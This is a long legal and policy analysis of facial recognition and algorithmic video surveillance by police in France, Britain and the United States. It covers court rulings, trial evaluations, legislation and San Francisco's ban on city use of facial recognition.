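A committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, evaluated the trial, and its report became public in January 2025. Results varied with the operator, the position of the cameras and the type of event. The software did fairly well on tasks with a simple rule, such as detecting when a person entered a closed zone or a vehicle went the wrong way. Its estimates of crowd density were uneven, and it had trouble detecting crowd movement, which is hard to define.

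The software did worst with abandoned objects. The national railway, SNCF, handled 270 such alerts, of which 62% were false and 21 (about 8%) were useful. Weapons and fires are so rare at concerts and matches that a trial of this size could not have shown much about how well the software detects them.

A false alert from this kind of software does less harm than a false face match because nobody gets stopped over it. If the software misclassifies a bench as a suitcase, an operator glances at it and moves on. But false alerts waste operators' attention, which the software is supposed to save.

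### An experiment until 2030

The trial was due to end on 31 March 2025. Parliament extended it through a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension that April. The Council found that the extension had no link, even an indirect one, to the original bill, as the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) pointed out in a later case. The ruling concerned parliamentary procedure, so it did not settle whether the cameras were acceptable.

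The power lapsed, and the government then revived it in a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics, which France will host. *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025), proposed on behalf of the Socialist group, would have deleted the article, but the National Assembly's law committee rejected it. According to the record published by the Assemblée nationale, a committee member who supported the article argued that the first trial had been too short to judge the technology. The same member approved of the new deadline of the end of 2027, well before the Games, because an experiment should not go on for ever.

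The 2027 end date for the camera trial lasted only a few months. In July 2026 parliament adopted Ripost, a broad law on everyday crime and public order. It came from the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, who had praised the Olympic trial when he was head of the Paris police. A government amendment published by the Assemblée nationale moved the end date to 31 December 2030. In a proposal also published by the Assemblée, Green members sought to keep the 2027 date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the cameras work.

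The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The extension remains in the law as article 50 and runs to 2030, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026).

Ripost also lets police use the software when there is no event. They may use it around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed, permanently or because of exceptional circumstances, to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. An authorisation can last three months, and the prefect can renew it for as long as the threat persists. The interior ministry will choose the types of building by ministerial order.

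The government defended the extension by arguing that it strictly kept the existing purposes, and the purpose is still to prevent terrorism and serious threats to safety. But a camera outside a major station could now run the software all year, filming mostly commuters rather than festival crowds. La Quadrature du Net calls this a strategy of small steps. Renaissance Numérique (2023), a French think tank, had already described the original scheme as a pseudo-experiment. That description looks fair after three years and two extensions. Parliament has lengthened and widened the trial since the committee reported, although the committee's findings gave little reason to do so.

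Shops did not get the same permission. Paul Midy, an MP from President Macron's party, wanted to legalise software that analyses customers' movements for signs of theft, but a joint committee of both houses dropped his amendment from Ripost. La Quadrature du Net reports that many shops use such software anyway, even though the Conseil d'État and the data protection authority, the CNIL, consider it illegal.

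### Searching the criminal records database

The 2023 law regulates the software attached to the cameras, but not what investigators later do with the recordings. Since 2012, French rules have allowed investigators to compare a face from a recording with photographs in the TAJ, the national police's criminal records database.

The law prevents an automatic link between a camera and the TAJ, but an officer can still make the link. If the software at a stadium flags someone climbing into a closed area, it is not allowed to identify him. But if officers then suspect him of an offence, an investigator can take a still from the same camera and run it against the TAJ.

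French police ran nearly 1,700 face searches a day in the TAJ in 2021. According to a Senate report from May 2022, the national police ran 498,871 that year and the gendarmerie, which polices mainly rural areas, ran about 117,000.

The TAJ holds records on police suspects as well as people convicted by courts. In October 2024 the CNIL reprimanded the interior and justice ministries because the records were often out of date, partly because prosecutors did not always report acquittals and dropped cases. People cleared by a court can therefore remain among the faces that police search.

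La Quadrature du Net asked the Conseil d'État to end the searches, but the court refused in April 2022. It accepted that facial recognition was strictly necessary because officers could not compare so many photographs by eye. This reasoning is weak because it doesn't show that police need to search a database of that size. The EU's Court of Justice has since required police to justify collecting biometric data case by case, which would give a new challenge a better chance.

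Ripost also expanded police use of number-plate readers. Police may now keep the data for a year and consult it outside a judicial investigation, according to La Quadrature du Net.

### Town police and the Grenoble ruling

French towns have their own police forces, and some bought video analysis software without waiting for a national law. The CNIL inspected several of them and published its findings in December 2024. It did not find that they had used facial recognition, but some were analysing live street video to detect suspicious behaviour or offences, which no law allowed outside the Olympic trial. The CNIL objected less to towns using the software on recordings that investigators had formally requested.

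A month later the administrative court in Grenoble ruled that Moirans, a town of about 8,000 people, was illegally using BriefCam, a program that can search hours of video for people or vehicles of a given appearance, and told the town to stop. La Quadrature du Net had brought the case. The town had argued that it used the software to help criminal investigations, so the ruling is hard to reconcile with the CNIL's more lenient position. It does not bind other French courts, but it suggests that a town needs explicit legal permission even for software that does not recognise faces.

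### Bridges v South Wales Police

British police have not needed such permission. The courts accept that police may watch and photograph people in public and keep the information under the common law, which judges rather than parliament have developed.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in court. He had been near the force's cameras on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018, and was on neither watchlist. The force used the technology about 50 times between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020). Its watchlists held 400 to 800 people, including suspects, vulnerable people and people "of possible interest" for intelligence purposes.

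In August 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds. The most important was that the force's rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The interference with private life was therefore not "in accordance with the law", as the Convention requires. The force's data protection impact assessment was also deficient because it assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to privacy. The force had also not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, though the court did not find that it was.

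The judges rejected the argument that scanning Bridges was disproportionate. They compared the potential benefits of the system with its effect on him, which they considered minor, and declined to add up the equally small effects on everyone else in the crowd. This reasoning helps the police a great deal, because the usual objection to live identification is that it scans thousands of people to find one, and that objection fails if a court considers the effect on each person separately.

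Still, the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) distinguishes the cameras from ordinary CCTV, placing live identification between keeping a written record of someone's presence at a protest and storing their fingerprints or DNA. The judges gave four reasons: the technology was new, it processed sensitive data, it did so automatically, and nearly everyone it scanned was of no interest to the police. They also wanted the immediate deletion of unmatched faces to be a binding requirement, not just a description of how the system worked.

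Police could continue because the Court of Appeal had condemned the rules rather than the technology. The court issued a declaration of what had been unlawful and accepted that a force's own policies can count as "law" for this purpose if the force publishes them. A force could therefore fix the main defect by writing a more precise policy, without waiting for Parliament.

### The case against the Metropolitan Police

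The next big case was about whether the London police's policy on facial recognition was precise enough. In February 2024 Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with a group supporting young people affected by violence, walked past facial recognition cameras near London Bridge. The system matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* says the stop lasted over 20 minutes, although he had shown several identity documents. The force later paid him a settlement. His case shows that the human check after an alert can fail too, particularly when the person stopped looks like the person on the watchlist.

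Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued. In September 2024, after the claim had begun, the force rewrote its policy and removed several broad watchlist categories, including "victims" and "associates" of other people on the list. The claimants then challenged the new version and lost on 21 April 2026.

The new policy allows live identification in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be in a particular place. It also limits who can go on a watchlist and requires senior approval and a proportionality assessment. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), these rules together prevent arbitrary decisions, though they leave police some discretion.

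The force's definition of a crime hotspot matters most for ordinary pedestrians. The force divides London into a grid of hexagons and scores each one on three years of crime data, according to *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026). A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate is in the top 25% for the local police command area, so about a quarter of the hexagons in even the safest area will qualify. The public can therefore see how police choose places, which is what the court had to decide, but a place can qualify without enough crime to justify scanning everyone there.

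Big Brother Watch argues that the policy permits cameras across the vast majority of London. The High Court refused to admit the expert reports behind this claim because the cameras' geographical reach did not determine whether the policy was lawful, so the claim may still be right.

The victory was narrow. The claimants had accepted that police may use the technology in principle, and they did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. Page notes that the court also did not decide whether the force had reused one watchlist in two places, and that it declined to consider permanent cameras, which it considered speculative. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) describes the cameras planned for the West End as temporary fixtures that staff monitor remotely, and reports that Big Brother Watch wants the force to wait for legislation. Thompson has said he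 intends to appeal.

### How many faces British police scan

The Metropolitan Police says it scanned more than three million faces in 2025, with 12 false alerts. Big Brother Watch puts the number of faces at 4.2 million. Either figure is at least six times what South Wales Police scanned in the two years that Bridges complained about. The High Court nonetheless rejected the argument that live identification had become materially more intrusive since his case.

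Other police forces are just starting to use facial recognition. Cambridgeshire Police scanned 56,000 faces in their first operations, in Peterborough (Elworthy, 2026, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*).

Correct alerts often do not lead to an arrest. According to Greater Manchester Police's register, 25 of the 52 confirmed matches in central Manchester had an outcome other than arrest and 13 led to no action. At a shopping precinct in nearby Pendleton, the cameras scanned 1,824 faces and produced no alerts.

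Police also use facial recognition to check on people who are not wanted. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival in London, they used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Ministers present this as a success. The people stopped had already served their sentences, however, and police had no reason to arrest most of them. Many people would support such checks on sex offenders, but their purpose is different from catching fugitives.

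### The law Britain plans

The British government now agrees that the existing rules are inadequate. It opened a consultation on 4 December 2025 and promised, in the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025), to respond within 12 weeks of the February deadline. It responded on 4 November 2026, about six months late. Meanwhile, police kept expanding their use of the technology, and ministers spent £11 million on more camera vans.

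The Home Office plans a statute covering facial recognition and similar technologies, a code of practice for police and a new watchdog. In extreme cases the watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Police would have to use independently tested software, and businesses would have a separate code. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) adds that the statute would extend to other public bodies and absorb the work of existing regulators.

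The central rule would require police use to be proportionate and "intelligence led", meaning that officers must believe wanted people could be in the area. Wanted people could be on almost any busy street in a city the size of London, so a loosely worded rule would change little. If Parliament instead required evidence about particular people on the watchlist, the rule would be closer to the AI Act's exceptions and would probably end most hotspot deployments.

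The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, called facial recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. The data protection regulator, the ICO, also supports police use if it is lawful, proportionate and transparent, according to its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026). Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, instead asked the government to ban live identification altogether, along with any facial recognition at protests. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) criticises the technology's spread through police forces and private companies without specific legislation.

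As Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster oversees police use of both technologies. He supports the plan but has found large gaps in it. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, how anyone will enforce the code for businesses, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to introduce the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules. Eight days later, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, according to its *New inquiry* (2026).

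### Statute or police policy

French police need a law that permits a new camera function before they can use it. The government has had to return to parliament for every extension, and it lost one of them in court. British police have been able to start under their general powers, leaving it to people like Bridges and Thompson to sue. These challengers had to raise money, show how the cameras affected them and persuade judges who consider only the arguments before them.

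A drawback of the French law is that it bars facial recognition on event cameras even to find a child missing at a festival, although the AI Act would let France permit it. British police can add the child's photograph to a watchlist.

French politicians extended the software trial after a lukewarm evaluation, much as British Transport Police extended theirs after it led to no arrests, so having a statute has not made them pay much more attention to evidence. The statute has kept facial recognition out of the trial, but it restricts only the software it describes, and French police still run hundreds of thousands of face searches a year under other rules. Britain's planned law would govern facial recognition itself, so in that respect it could cover more than the French statute, even if it permits much more.

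## Who has the legal power to ban AI in public in the United States

American courts can require police to get a warrant before using AI to track someone's movements for weeks, but courts are unlikely to forbid face recognition in public without new legislation. City councils, state legislatures and Congress can all pass bans, though each has power over different people. A city can stop its own police from scanning faces, but not federal immigration officers working there.

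### What people show in public

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from "unreasonable searches and seizures" by the government. Police usually need a warrant if what they do counts as a search. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that the amendment does not protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public. Courts have since asked whether police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

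People have little expectation of privacy in their faces. In 1973, the Supreme Court let a grand jury order suspects to record their voices, and remarked that nobody can reasonably expect their face to be "a mystery to the world". In 1983, it held in *United States v. Knotts* that police had not carried out a search when they used a hidden radio beeper to follow a car, since anyone on the road could have watched the same journey.

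Police can argue from these cases that face recognition only speeds up what an officer with a wanted poster has always done. Critics can reply that people on the street show their faces but not their names, and that no officer could recognise thousands of strangers. The Supreme Court has not decided between these arguments. Lower courts have generally let police look up a number plate without a warrant, even though a plate doesn't show the owner's name either. But plates differ from faces because states issue them so that officials can identify cars.

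### Tracking over time

The Supreme Court has been more protective of privacy when technology gives police a long record of someone's movements. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI had obtained 127 days of phone location records for a man suspected of robbing shops. The records placed his phone at 12,898 points, about 100 a day. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days or more of such records is a search, for which police generally need a warrant. The majority stressed that the records revealed much about a person's life, that people could hardly avoid creating them, and that police could look back at the past movements of anyone with a phone.

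A citywide network of face recognition cameras would have much the same features. However, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Carpenter* that the ruling did not call into question conventional tools "such as security cameras". A government lawyer would argue that the network consists of security cameras, while a defence lawyer would argue that the record it produces matters more.

The closest ruling on cameras concerns Baltimore, where police hired a company in 2020 to photograph about 90% of the city from planes, once a second, for up to 12 hours a day. Each person appeared only as a dot, but police could follow a dot from a shooting to a house and check it against street cameras and number-plate readers on the way. A local group, Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, sued. In June 2021 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, ruled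 8–7 that police had violated the Fourth Amendment by accessing these records without a warrant.

The majority rejected the police's argument that nobody could recognise a dot, because police could work out who the person was from where the dot began and ended the day. Face recognition would make that step unnecessary, so the ruling should apply more strongly to a stored archive of everyone's faces and locations. But the ruling is binding only in the five states in that circuit, and other courts have been more permissive. Also in 2021, the Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, allowed federal agents to film a suspect's house from utility poles for about 18 months without a warrant.

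### Number-plate readers

The newest disputes about long-term tracking concern number-plate readers, because many cities now have enough of them to record the same car several times a day. In 2020 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod revealed too little to amount to a search. The court added that enough cameras in enough places would amount to a search, but it did not say how many.

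Two drivers in Norfolk, Virginia, sued the city in 2024 over its network of more than 170 Flock Safety cameras. The cameras had recorded one of the drivers, Lee Schmidt, 526 times in about four and a half months. A federal judge let the case proceed in February 2025 but ruled for the city in January 2026, finding that the cameras did not capture enough to reveal the whole of a person's movements. The drivers' lawyers, from the Institute for Justice, said they would appeal.

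The Norfolk judge had to follow the Baltimore ruling, so his decision shows how much can depend on gaps in camera coverage. The Baltimore planes followed everyone continuously, while a plate reader records a car only when it passes. That distinction will weaken as cities add cameras. It also gives police no clear rule, because adding cameras could make a lawful network unlawful.

A lawsuit that civil liberties groups filed against San Jose, California, in November 2025 avoids part of this problem. It relies on the state constitution and challenges officers' warrantless searches of the stored records, not the cameras themselves.

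### What courts could forbid without a statute

Under these precedents, a court could order police to stop using a dense camera network to reconstruct someone's movements over several weeks without a warrant, or exclude the resulting evidence from a trial. It would find it much harder to stop a van that checks each passer-by once against a watchlist and deletes the data of those who don't match, as in London, because that resembles a glance more than a record of someone's movements.

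Even a successful Fourth Amendment challenge would normally lead a court to require a warrant rather than ban the technology. It also could not help someone whose face a supermarket scans, because the amendment limits only the government and those acting for it.

People who stay away from protests because they fear cameras face another obstacle to suing. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a case about the army's monitoring of political activity because the people suing said only that the monitoring's existence deterred them. They had not shown that the army had harmed them or was about to. An American protester arrested after police used face recognition to find him, as Nikolay Glukhin was in Moscow, could sue over the arrest, but someone who stayed home after reading about it probably could not.

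### Cities, states and Congress

A ban on face recognition itself therefore has to come mainly from legislators. City councils can most easily restrict their own departments, as San Francisco did in 2019, because they control the departments' budgets and rules. Their power over businesses is less secure, since cities have only the powers their states give them. Portland could regulate its shops, but a 2023 Texas law stops cities from making their own rules in broad fields such as business and commerce unless state law allows it.

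States have a general power to legislate, so they can bind police, businesses and private individuals. Illinois, for example, requires companies to get consent before they collect faceprints, the templates that face recognition software makes. A state can extend a city's ban to every police force within its borders. It can also cancel the ban, and the city would normally have no constitutional grounds to object.

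Congress needs a specific power in the Constitution for each law it passes. Its power over trade between states is broad enough to cover face recognition software sold across the country and the businesses that use it. Congress also decides what federal agencies may do and buy. A valid federal law overrides any state or city law that conflicts with it.

Congress may not order a state legislature to pass a ban or make state officials enforce a federal one, but it can offer states money on the condition that they do so. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of federal highway funding from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Such conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the funding. In 2012 the Court added that the threatened loss must not be so large that states have no real choice.

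Congress might be able to restrict local police more directly. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that stopped state motor vehicle departments from selling drivers' personal data, because the law regulated what states did with their own databases and did not require them to regulate anyone else. Congress could describe a ban on police face searches in the same way. States would reply that the drivers' data was a commodity they sold, whereas finding suspects is a basic function of state government.

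### Why local bans do not bind federal agents

Federal law is supreme under the Constitution, and the Supreme Court has held since 1819 that states may not control the federal government's operations. In 1920 it ruled that Maryland could not punish a postal driver for lacking a state driving licence, because the state would then be deciding who was fit to deliver the mail. A city that tried to fine federal officers for using face recognition in their work would almost certainly lose in court for the same reason.

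The issue became urgent when Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets officers scan a person's face on the spot. EPIC (2026) reports that ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) have used face recognition to identify people and check their citizenship. ICE does not let people refuse a scan and keeps the data for 15 years. In *Markey, Wyden, and Merkley Demand ICE Stop Using Mobile Facial Recognition App* (Office of Sen. Edward J. Markey, 2025), three Democratic senators raised concerns about privacy and free speech. Their letter had no legal force, and they later had to write again.

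San Francisco's police may not scan a bystander's face at a demonstration, but the city's ordinance doesn't stop an ICE officer standing next to them from doing so. The city can refuse to run searches for the officer or to hand over its own video, because the federal government can't force local officials to carry out its programmes. Refusing deprives federal agents of some data but has little effect on an app that uses their own phones and databases. A state can also override a city's refusal by ordering local police to cooperate.

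Some local officers enforce immigration law under agreements with the federal government, known as 287(g) agreements. It is less clear whether a city's ban still binds these officers while they act under federal supervision. A city can avoid the question by declining to sign such an agreement, unless state law requires it to sign.

Federal agents still have to obey the Constitution. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that police may not stop someone just to identify them without reasonable suspicion of an offence. An officer who detains a pedestrian to scan their face is therefore easier to challenge than one who takes a photograph from across the road. In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security, to which both agencies belong, over its immigration operations, including face scans in the street. They had to ask a court to limit the scans because neither could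 do so by passing a law.

### The right to record

Legislators who want to restrict private use of AI have to consider the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. It is rarely a problem for a ban on police use, because it protects private speakers against the government and does not give police departments a right to scan faces. A ban that covers shops, journalists or people wearing camera glasses is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

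Federal appeals courts in much of the country recognise a right to film police officers at work in public. In *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011), one of them ruled in favour of a man whom Boston police had arrested for filming another arrest on his phone. These courts reason that people could not publish such recordings if the government could stop them from filming. Courts would therefore probably strike down a general ban on cameras in the street, even one meant to prevent face recognition.

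A ban on extracting faceprints interferes much less with this right. A bystander could still film a march, publish the video and describe everyone in it. But companies can point to *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions and the use of that data in marketing. The Court said that creating and sharing information counts as speech. A faceprint is also information, and a company can create one from a photograph that anyone may look at.

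### ACLU v. Clearview AI

An Illinois court considered this argument after the ACLU and several other organisations sued Clearview AI in May 2020. The groups said the company had broken Illinois's biometric privacy law by building a face database from billions of online photographs without asking anyone for consent.

Clearview compared itself to a search engine. It argued that the photographs were public and that the First Amendment protected its right to collect and analyse them. The ACLU answered that taking a faceprint is conduct, not speech, even though it produces information. If Clearview were right, governments could hardly regulate any technology that extracts private facts from what people can't help showing.

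In August 2021 Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that Clearview's activity had some First Amendment protection, but did not apply the strictest test, which few laws survive. The Illinois law's restrictions on faceprints did not depend on any message they conveyed, so the state needed only a substantial interest and a law that burdened speech no more than necessary. She found that the law met this test. Under the law, Clearview could still collect and republish photographs, and could make faceprints of people who agreed.

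The ruling supports laws that separate filming from identification, but it is a weak precedent because it came from a trial court early in the case, and the parties settled in May 2022 before any appeals court could review it. Clearview agreed not to give most private companies and individuals in the country access to its database. It also agreed to stop serving Illinois's state and local agencies for five years, though police elsewhere could keep using the database.

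The judge's reasoning also fits a consent requirement better than a complete ban. Portland's rule has no exception for consent, so a company could argue that the city restricts more than it needs to. The city could reply that its rule applies only where businesses serve the public, and that people who have to buy food or see a doctor are not free to refuse consent. A reporter who used face recognition on a shop's video to identify a police officer who hid his badge would have a stronger case against such a ban than the shop's owner, because identifying the officer is part of reporting on the police.

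### The federal bills

Only the federal government can effectively restrict its own officers' use of face recognition. The president could order agencies to stop, but a later president could reverse the order. Two bills in Congress would make the restriction law. Senators Ed Markey, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden and Representative Pramila Jayapal introduced the narrower one on 5 February 2026 (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026). Wyden said agents were scanning people's faces on the street to run them through surveillance systems.

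The *ICE Out of Our Faces Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would ban immigration officers from acquiring, possessing or using software that recognises people by face, voice or gait, whether live or from a recording. It would apply to officers and contractors of ICE and CBP, and to local officers deputised under 287(g) agreements. They also could not use results from someone else's system, so ICE could not avoid the ban by asking local police to run the search. Within 30 days, the agencies would have to delete everything they had collected for these systems, including data from before the law.

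The ban has no exception for ports of entry, where CBP compares travellers' faces with stored photographs, so it would apparently also end face recognition at American passport control. But it would not cover the FBI or other federal agencies, even if they used the same kind of app in the same places.

The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act is broader. Its sponsors first introduced it in June 2020 with no time limit, according to Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020). A later version appears in the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (2023). Targeted News Service carries the start of Jayapal's announcement of the bill's reintroduction in September 2026.

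| | ICE Out of Our Faces Act | Moratorium Act |
|---|---|---|
| Federal officers covered | ICE and CBP | All federal agencies |
| State and local police | Only officers deputised for immigration enforcement | Their governments need a similar moratorium to get certain grants |
| Who could sue over a breach | People affected and state attorneys general | People affected and state attorneys general |
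| Stricter state and local laws | Remain, unless they conflict with the limits on immigration officers | Remain |

The sponsors cited the mobile app as one reason for reviving the moratorium. It would last until Congress passed another law to lift it (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026). Federal agencies would need explicit authorisation from Congress to use biometric systems (Kimery, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, 2026). A future Congress could therefore permit one use, such as passport control, and leave the rest banned.

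The grant condition would probably affect local police less than the ban would affect federal agencies. The 2020 version relied on Byrne grants, the main federal programme of general support for local law enforcement. These grants total a few hundred million dollars a year, while state and local governments spend well over $100 billion on police. A large city that valued face recognition could give up the money. A larger penalty would put more pressure on police to comply, but states could then challenge it as coercion.

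Members of Congress are also trying to restrict number-plate readers through federal spending. Representative Rashida Tlaib introduced a bill in October 2026 to prohibit federal funding for surveillance systems such as Flock's, according to CBS News' *Rep. Rashida Tlaib introduces bill to prohibit federal funding for Flock technology*. Under the bill, cities could still buy the cameras with local taxes.

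None of these bills is close to becoming law. They expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control the House, which improves the chances of a hearing or a vote there. President Donald Trump could still veto a bill that stopped immigration officers from using face recognition, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

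### Federal preemption

Some members of Congress want to add a federal ban, but the Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws through preemption, in which the law of a higher level of government displaces a state or local rule. The widest version, a provision the House passed in May 2025, would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. It could have cancelled many of the bans that apply to businesses. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

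With *Executive Order 14365* (2025), signed on 11 December, the Trump administration then tried to achieve part of this without Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. A state with a face recognition ban might lose funding or be sued, but its ban would remain in force unless a court struck it down.

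In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a draft policy statement that federal law overrides state AI laws, such as Colorado's, where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The draft mainly concerns state laws that might make developers change what their models produce. Portland's rule against scanning shoppers' faces does not do that, so the argument would be difficult to use against it.

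Colorado's experience suggests that federal pressure can lead a state to change its AI law even without a court ruling. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the state's 2024 AI law. In May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement before any court had decided the cases.

The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is much narrower than the 2025 provision. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four others introduced it on 23 July, and that the House sent it to committee the same day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion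 in damage, from a single incident.

The bill expressly preserves state rules on how businesses and individuals use AI, and on what state governments buy and use. San Francisco's ban on facial recognition by city departments and Portland's ban on its use by businesses would therefore almost certainly survive. Illinois's biometric privacy law should survive too, although a developer that collects faceprints to train a model might argue that the state is regulating developers. That argument looks weak because consent to face scanning is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

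As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on AI, and the dispute was about which state laws a national standard should replace. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that at a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said conflicting state rules could drive smaller companies out of some states. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Trahan moved towards Butler's position in November, when she proposed that state laws more protective than the federal bill should stand.

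Even a much broader federal law would have difficulty cancelling bans on government use. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that Congress can preempt state law only by regulating private actors, not by giving orders to states. A city that forbids its own police to buy face recognition is managing its own staff. In 2004 the Court also refused to read a federal telecommunications law as overriding Missouri's limits on its own cities, because Congress had not clearly said so. Bans on businesses have no such protection. If Congress gave shops a right to use face recognition nationwide, the federal law would override Portland's rule, but San Francisco could still bar its police from using the software.

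## City and state bans on government use of facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. About two dozen cities followed. Their ordinances are similar, but small differences in wording determine whether police may ask a neighbouring force to run a search, or use a match that another agency sends them unasked. Most state legislatures that have acted have regulated police use rather than banned it. Virginia banned local police from using the technology in 2021 and allowed it again a year later.

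### San Francisco's ordinance

San Francisco's ban is one subsection of a longer law on surveillance technology. The original version, in the Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019), made it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" any face recognition technology or any information obtained from it. "Obtain" covers a free trial or a gift as well as a purchase, "retain" covers a system the department already owns, and "access" covers logging in to somebody else's system. The ban on information stops a department from relying on a search it could not lawfully run itself.

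The ordinance defines face recognition as an automated or semi-automated process that helps to identify or verify someone by their face. This includes retrospective identification, which the AI Act's ban leaves out. The ordinance also has no exception for terrorism or kidnapping. But the ban covers only faces. Gait and voice recognition count as ordinary surveillance technology, so the police can acquire them with the supervisors' approval.

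The ban binds the city's departments, including the police, but the district attorney and the sheriff can opt out when they investigate or prosecute. They must certify in writing that they need a particular technology, and either explain how the law would obstruct their work or declare that explaining would obstruct it. The certificate is a public record, and the supervisors can ask the official to appear at a hearing, but the ordinance does not let them refuse the exemption. This exception could undo much of the ban if the district attorney's investigators ran searches in cases that the police bring to the office. Federally regulated parts of the airport and port are also exempt.

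In December 2019, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) added an exception to the city's ban for phones and other products with built-in face recognition. It also narrowed the ban to face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". This second change may matter more because, under a literal reading, an officer who runs a photograph through an app on a private phone does not break the ban.

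The new phrase's effect on searches by other agencies is unclear. San Francisco police may use a match from another force's software if the phrase describes the system that produced the match, but they may not open it on a work computer if the phrase describes where officers receive it. The stricter reading fits the rest of the ordinance better, because the ordinance excuses receiving a match by accident only if the department did not request it. Biometric Update reported that San Francisco police have nonetheless asked other agencies to run searches.

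The current text of San Francisco's law (City and County of San Francisco, 2019) lets departments use unapproved surveillance technology for up to seven days when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. This emergency rule probably doesn't allow police to use face recognition, even though the law lists it as a surveillance technology, because the ban applies "notwithstanding" the other provisions.

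For other tools, such as number-plate readers, a department must write a policy and an impact report and take the policy to a public hearing of the city's technology committee. The supervisors then vote, and their stated policy is to approve a tool only if its benefits outweigh its costs, the rules for its use protect civil liberties, and it will not have a disparate impact on any community. A department needs this approval before it applies for a grant to buy the tool.

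Voters loosened the process for the police in March 2024 by approving Proposition E, which introduced the one-year grace period for new tools. After that year, the police can keep using a tool unless the supervisors vote to reject its policy. Under the old rule, the police could not use a tool that the supervisors had never discussed.

Proposition E also exempted police cameras and drones from the whole surveillance chapter, which includes the ban on face recognition. Mission Local (2024) reported that the City Attorney's Office expected the measure to allow cameras with face recognition, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, believed that the 2019 ban would still apply. The wording favours the City Attorney's Office, because the San Francisco Police Department's *Public Safety Camera Ordinance* exempts the cameras without preserving the ban. However, the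 ordinance describes the cameras as recording systems at fixed locations, so a court could decide that software for searching the recordings is a separate technology and still illegal.

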